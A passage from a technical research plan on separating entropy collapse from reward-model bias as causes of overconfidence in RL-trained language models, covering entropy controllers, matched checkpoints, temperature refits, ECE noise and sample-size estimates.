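The difference between reward models on a single path is a controlled direct effect (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). It may be larger on one path than on the other, so the experiment needs both paths.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, describe a controller that could follow such a path. It multiplies positive advantages by $1+\alpha$ and negative ones by $1-\alpha$, where

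$$\alpha_t = K_p\,(H_t - H^{\text{target}}_t) + K_i\sum_{k<t}(H_k - H^{\text{target}}_k).$$

If entropy is 0.1 below the target, $K_p = 2$ and past errors sum to zero, then $\alpha = -0.2$. Training then gives responses with positive advantages a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of 1.2, which raises entropy. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum over past errors is necessary when training reuses responses from an older version of the policy, as PPO does when it makes several updates on one batch. Without this sum, entropy settles slightly away from the target. Their final version changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above a threshold such as 95%.

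This controller changes how much the policy learns from good and bad responses, so it could affect calibration by means other than entropy. Repeating the experiment with a different kind of controller would help check for this. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reduces each token's advantage by an amount that grows with the token's log-probability, and one version of this correction is formally equivalent to an entropy bonus. Its controller doubles the correction's strength when entropy is below target and halves it when entropy is above. When the strength gets very small, its sign flips, so the correction can also push entropy down.

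A simpler rule can only push entropy up. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used the entropy measured on 1,000 prompts before training as a floor. The coefficient on the entropy bonus rose by a fixed amount at each step while entropy was below the floor, and fell while entropy was above it, when the bonus was off. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving. This rule could keep a run's entropy from collapsing, but it couldn't make a run with the accurate reward model follow a lower entropy path.

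The researchers also have to decide which kind of entropy to control. *STARE* (2026) compares the average entropy of a whole batch with its target, while *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) uses the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each response. Neither quantity measures how much the final answers vary. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues drew 32 responses per maths question and calculated entropy over both tokens and final answers.

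| Model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

In both models, reinforcement learning made token choices less certain but final answers much more uniform. Sampling confidence could therefore rise sharply even if a controller held token entropy constant. The experiment should track answer entropy in every run, grouping open-ended answers by meaning. If answer entropy differs between reward models on the same token-entropy path, entropy collapse could still explain differences in sampling confidence. Multiple-choice prompts are easier to control because researchers can set the entropy target for the answer letter itself.

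Tests of these controllers used rewards that a program can check, mostly in maths. An experiment that uses a learned reward model should therefore start with a short pilot to check that entropy follows its target path.

### Comparing checkpoints along each run

Using checkpoints from the ordinary runs as evidence takes less compute. Researchers can save a checkpoint every 20 steps and compare the two reward models at checkpoints where the policies have equal entropy, equal KL divergence from the reference model, or equal accuracy.

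| Matched on | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Accuracy, training time, the earlier path of entropy, and which tokens are uncertain |
| KL divergence | Whether the policy changed its answers or only its style |
| Accuracy | Entropy, and which questions the policy gets right |

Two policies could have the same average entropy even if one varies mainly in its wording and the other in its answers. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that, during the early, fast-improving part of training, entropy fell most in tokens unrelated to the task. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) found that average entropy fell between steps 140 and 220, while tokens with very high entropy became more common.

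*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* found that entropy over all of training predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end. The same may be true of calibration, which the paper didn't measure.

Matching the policies on accuracy makes the comparison easiest to interpret, because any difference in the calibration gap is then a difference in mean confidence. But two policies that are both right on 70% of questions may be right on different ones, and a biased reward model could do harm on the questions where they differ.

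Matching has the same weakness as the regression, since the reward model affects all three quantities. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that such comparisons generally have no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the matched variable unchanged. Matching the average of several repeats is safer than matching single runs, because it avoids pairing a typical run with an unusual one, as in the invented case above. Even then, one group will usually have trained for longer. Matched checkpoints can only provide supporting evidence for the result of the controlled runs.

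### What remains after a temperature refit

If a reward model only sharpened the policy, a single temperature should remove most of the calibration error. Researchers would fit a temperature for each run on half of the held-out questions, then compare ECE on the other half. They should do the same for the reference model, because any error that remains there after fitting existed before preference training.

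Both halves need the same mix of subjects. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted to one dataset often works badly on another. An error that remained on an unfamiliar subject might therefore come from the refit and be weak evidence about the reward model.

A more flexible correction would be worse for this purpose because it could move the right answer back to the top, hiding the damage from a biased reward model. The matrix that Sahoo fitted, for example, could reorder the options, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

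The next example uses invented numbers. A calibrated reference model answers 1,000 questions with two options each. It gives its favourite option 80% on 500 of them and 60% on the rest. Three training runs start from this model:

- In the sharpened run, training squares every probability and rescales, so 80% becomes 94% and 60% becomes 69%.
- In the biased run, the reward model favours popular misconceptions. On 100 questions that the reference model answered correctly at 80%, the two options trade probabilities.
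- In the combined run, both changes happen.

| Run | Entropy | Accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | ECE after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.85 bits | 70% | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 0.61 bits | 70% | +0.12 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Biased | 0.85 bits | 60% | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Combined | 0.61 bits | 60% | +0.22 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The sharpened and biased runs have nearly the same gap but differ in the other columns. Sharpening lowered entropy without changing accuracy or AUROC, and a temperature of 2 reverses it completely. Entropy didn't change in the biased run, so entropy collapse can't explain its overconfidence. Its best temperature, 2.9, lowers the two confidence levels to 62% and 54%, although the model is right on 60% of the questions in both groups. The combined run has the entropy of the sharpened run and the accuracy, AUROC and remaining error of the biased one.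 Undoing the sharpening would cut its gap from 0.22 to 0.10.

Real runs will be messier than this example. ECE can be low after a refit even when options have traded places, so researchers also need to compare the adjusted probabilities with the reference model's on each question, as described earlier. In the sharpened run the two would match on every question, and in the biased run they would differ most on the 100 questions where the options traded places. Random noise in the reward model could also make options trade places, so the last check is whether its scores on those questions share a pattern, such as favouring misconceptions.

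### Why stated confidence needs its own test

A model could end every response with "Confidence: 95%" while its average token entropy stayed high. If a response has 200 tokens and the entropy of the token that gives the number falls from 2 bits to zero, the average falls by only 0.01 bits. A controller would barely react, and slightly more varied wording elsewhere could offset the drop.

If a model always stated 95% confidence and was right on 75% of questions, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would be +0.20 and its AUROC would be 0.5. The runs with controlled entropy should therefore include prompts that ask for a confidence score, and researchers should compare the gap, the AUROC and the spread of the scores.

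Sharpening can also affect these numbers by making the most common one even more common, but it doesn't change their order of frequency. If the reference model most often gives 80% for a given question and answer and the trained model most often gives 95%, something other than sharpening must have made 95% the most common, probably the reward.

A reward can greatly change a model's reported uncertainty. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), reinforcement learning towards calibrated, entropy-based targets cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.07 on trivia questions, while a Brier reward cut it to 0.16. On the maths set GSM8K, the entropy-based targets cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but with the Brier reward it was 0.33.

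### Measurement errors that could imitate either account

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance moves the accuracy of each bin away from its confidence. With $N$ questions in $M$ equally full bins and accuracy near $a$, the expected value is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)M}{N}}.$$

For 1,000 questions, ten bins and 60% accuracy, this is about 0.04, as large as the error that remained in the invented biased run. With 10,000 questions it falls to about 0.012. The same formula gives between 0.04 and 0.05 for Sahoo's test of 800 questions in 11 bins, so chance could account for much of the error that remained after his rescaling. To find the right baseline, researchers can treat each adjusted probability as correct, simulate right and wrong answers from it many times, and calculate ECE each time. They could also use the Brier score, which doesn't need bins.

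Changes in format can look like changes in confidence. If training teaches a policy to begin with "The answer is" instead of a letter, the letters A to D may have only 10% of the probability at the first position, down from 90%. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 then gives a confidence figure based on a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of the total. Researchers should place the same opening words before the letter in every run and report the total probability of the four letters before rescaling.

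Response length affects total and average entropy differently. Shen adds up entropy over all the tokens in a response, while the controllers above use the average per token. If responses grow from 100 tokens at 0.4 bits each to 200 tokens at 0.3 bits each, the average falls but the total rises from 40 to 60 bits. Wu and colleagues also record each incomplete response as "NA" and count it as an answer, so a policy that often reaches the length limit can seem to give consistent answers.

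All runs should also use the same numerical precision. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* shows that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the probability ratio in PPO's clipped objective too large on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach the upper clipping limit too early, while those whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy.

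### Results that would refute each account

The experiment would rule out entropy collapse as the explanation for answer-token or sampling confidence if the biased reward model still produced a larger gap when both groups followed the same entropy path. The result should hold with both kinds of controller, and the groups must also have matching answer entropy. With four runs per group and a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04. For stated confidence, it would rule out entropy collapse if the biased reward model caused a less common confidence number to become the most common one while token entropy stayed on its path.

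The reward account fails if the two reward models produce practically the same gap on the same path, and lowering entropy with the accurate reward model reproduces the extra overconfidence. A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small experiment could miss a real effect. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as practically the same, such as a difference within 0.02 either way, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing this test takes about

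$$n = 2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\left(\frac{0.02}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 17$$

runs per group, where the fraction is the standard deviation between runs divided by the margin. At 14 to 20 processor-hours each, those 34 runs would take roughly 480 to 680 hours for a single path.

Both explanations may be partly right. If the biased reward model adds 0.08 to the gap in ordinary runs and 0.05 when entropy follows the accurate path, lower entropy accounts for some of the overconfidence, but most of it needs another explanation.
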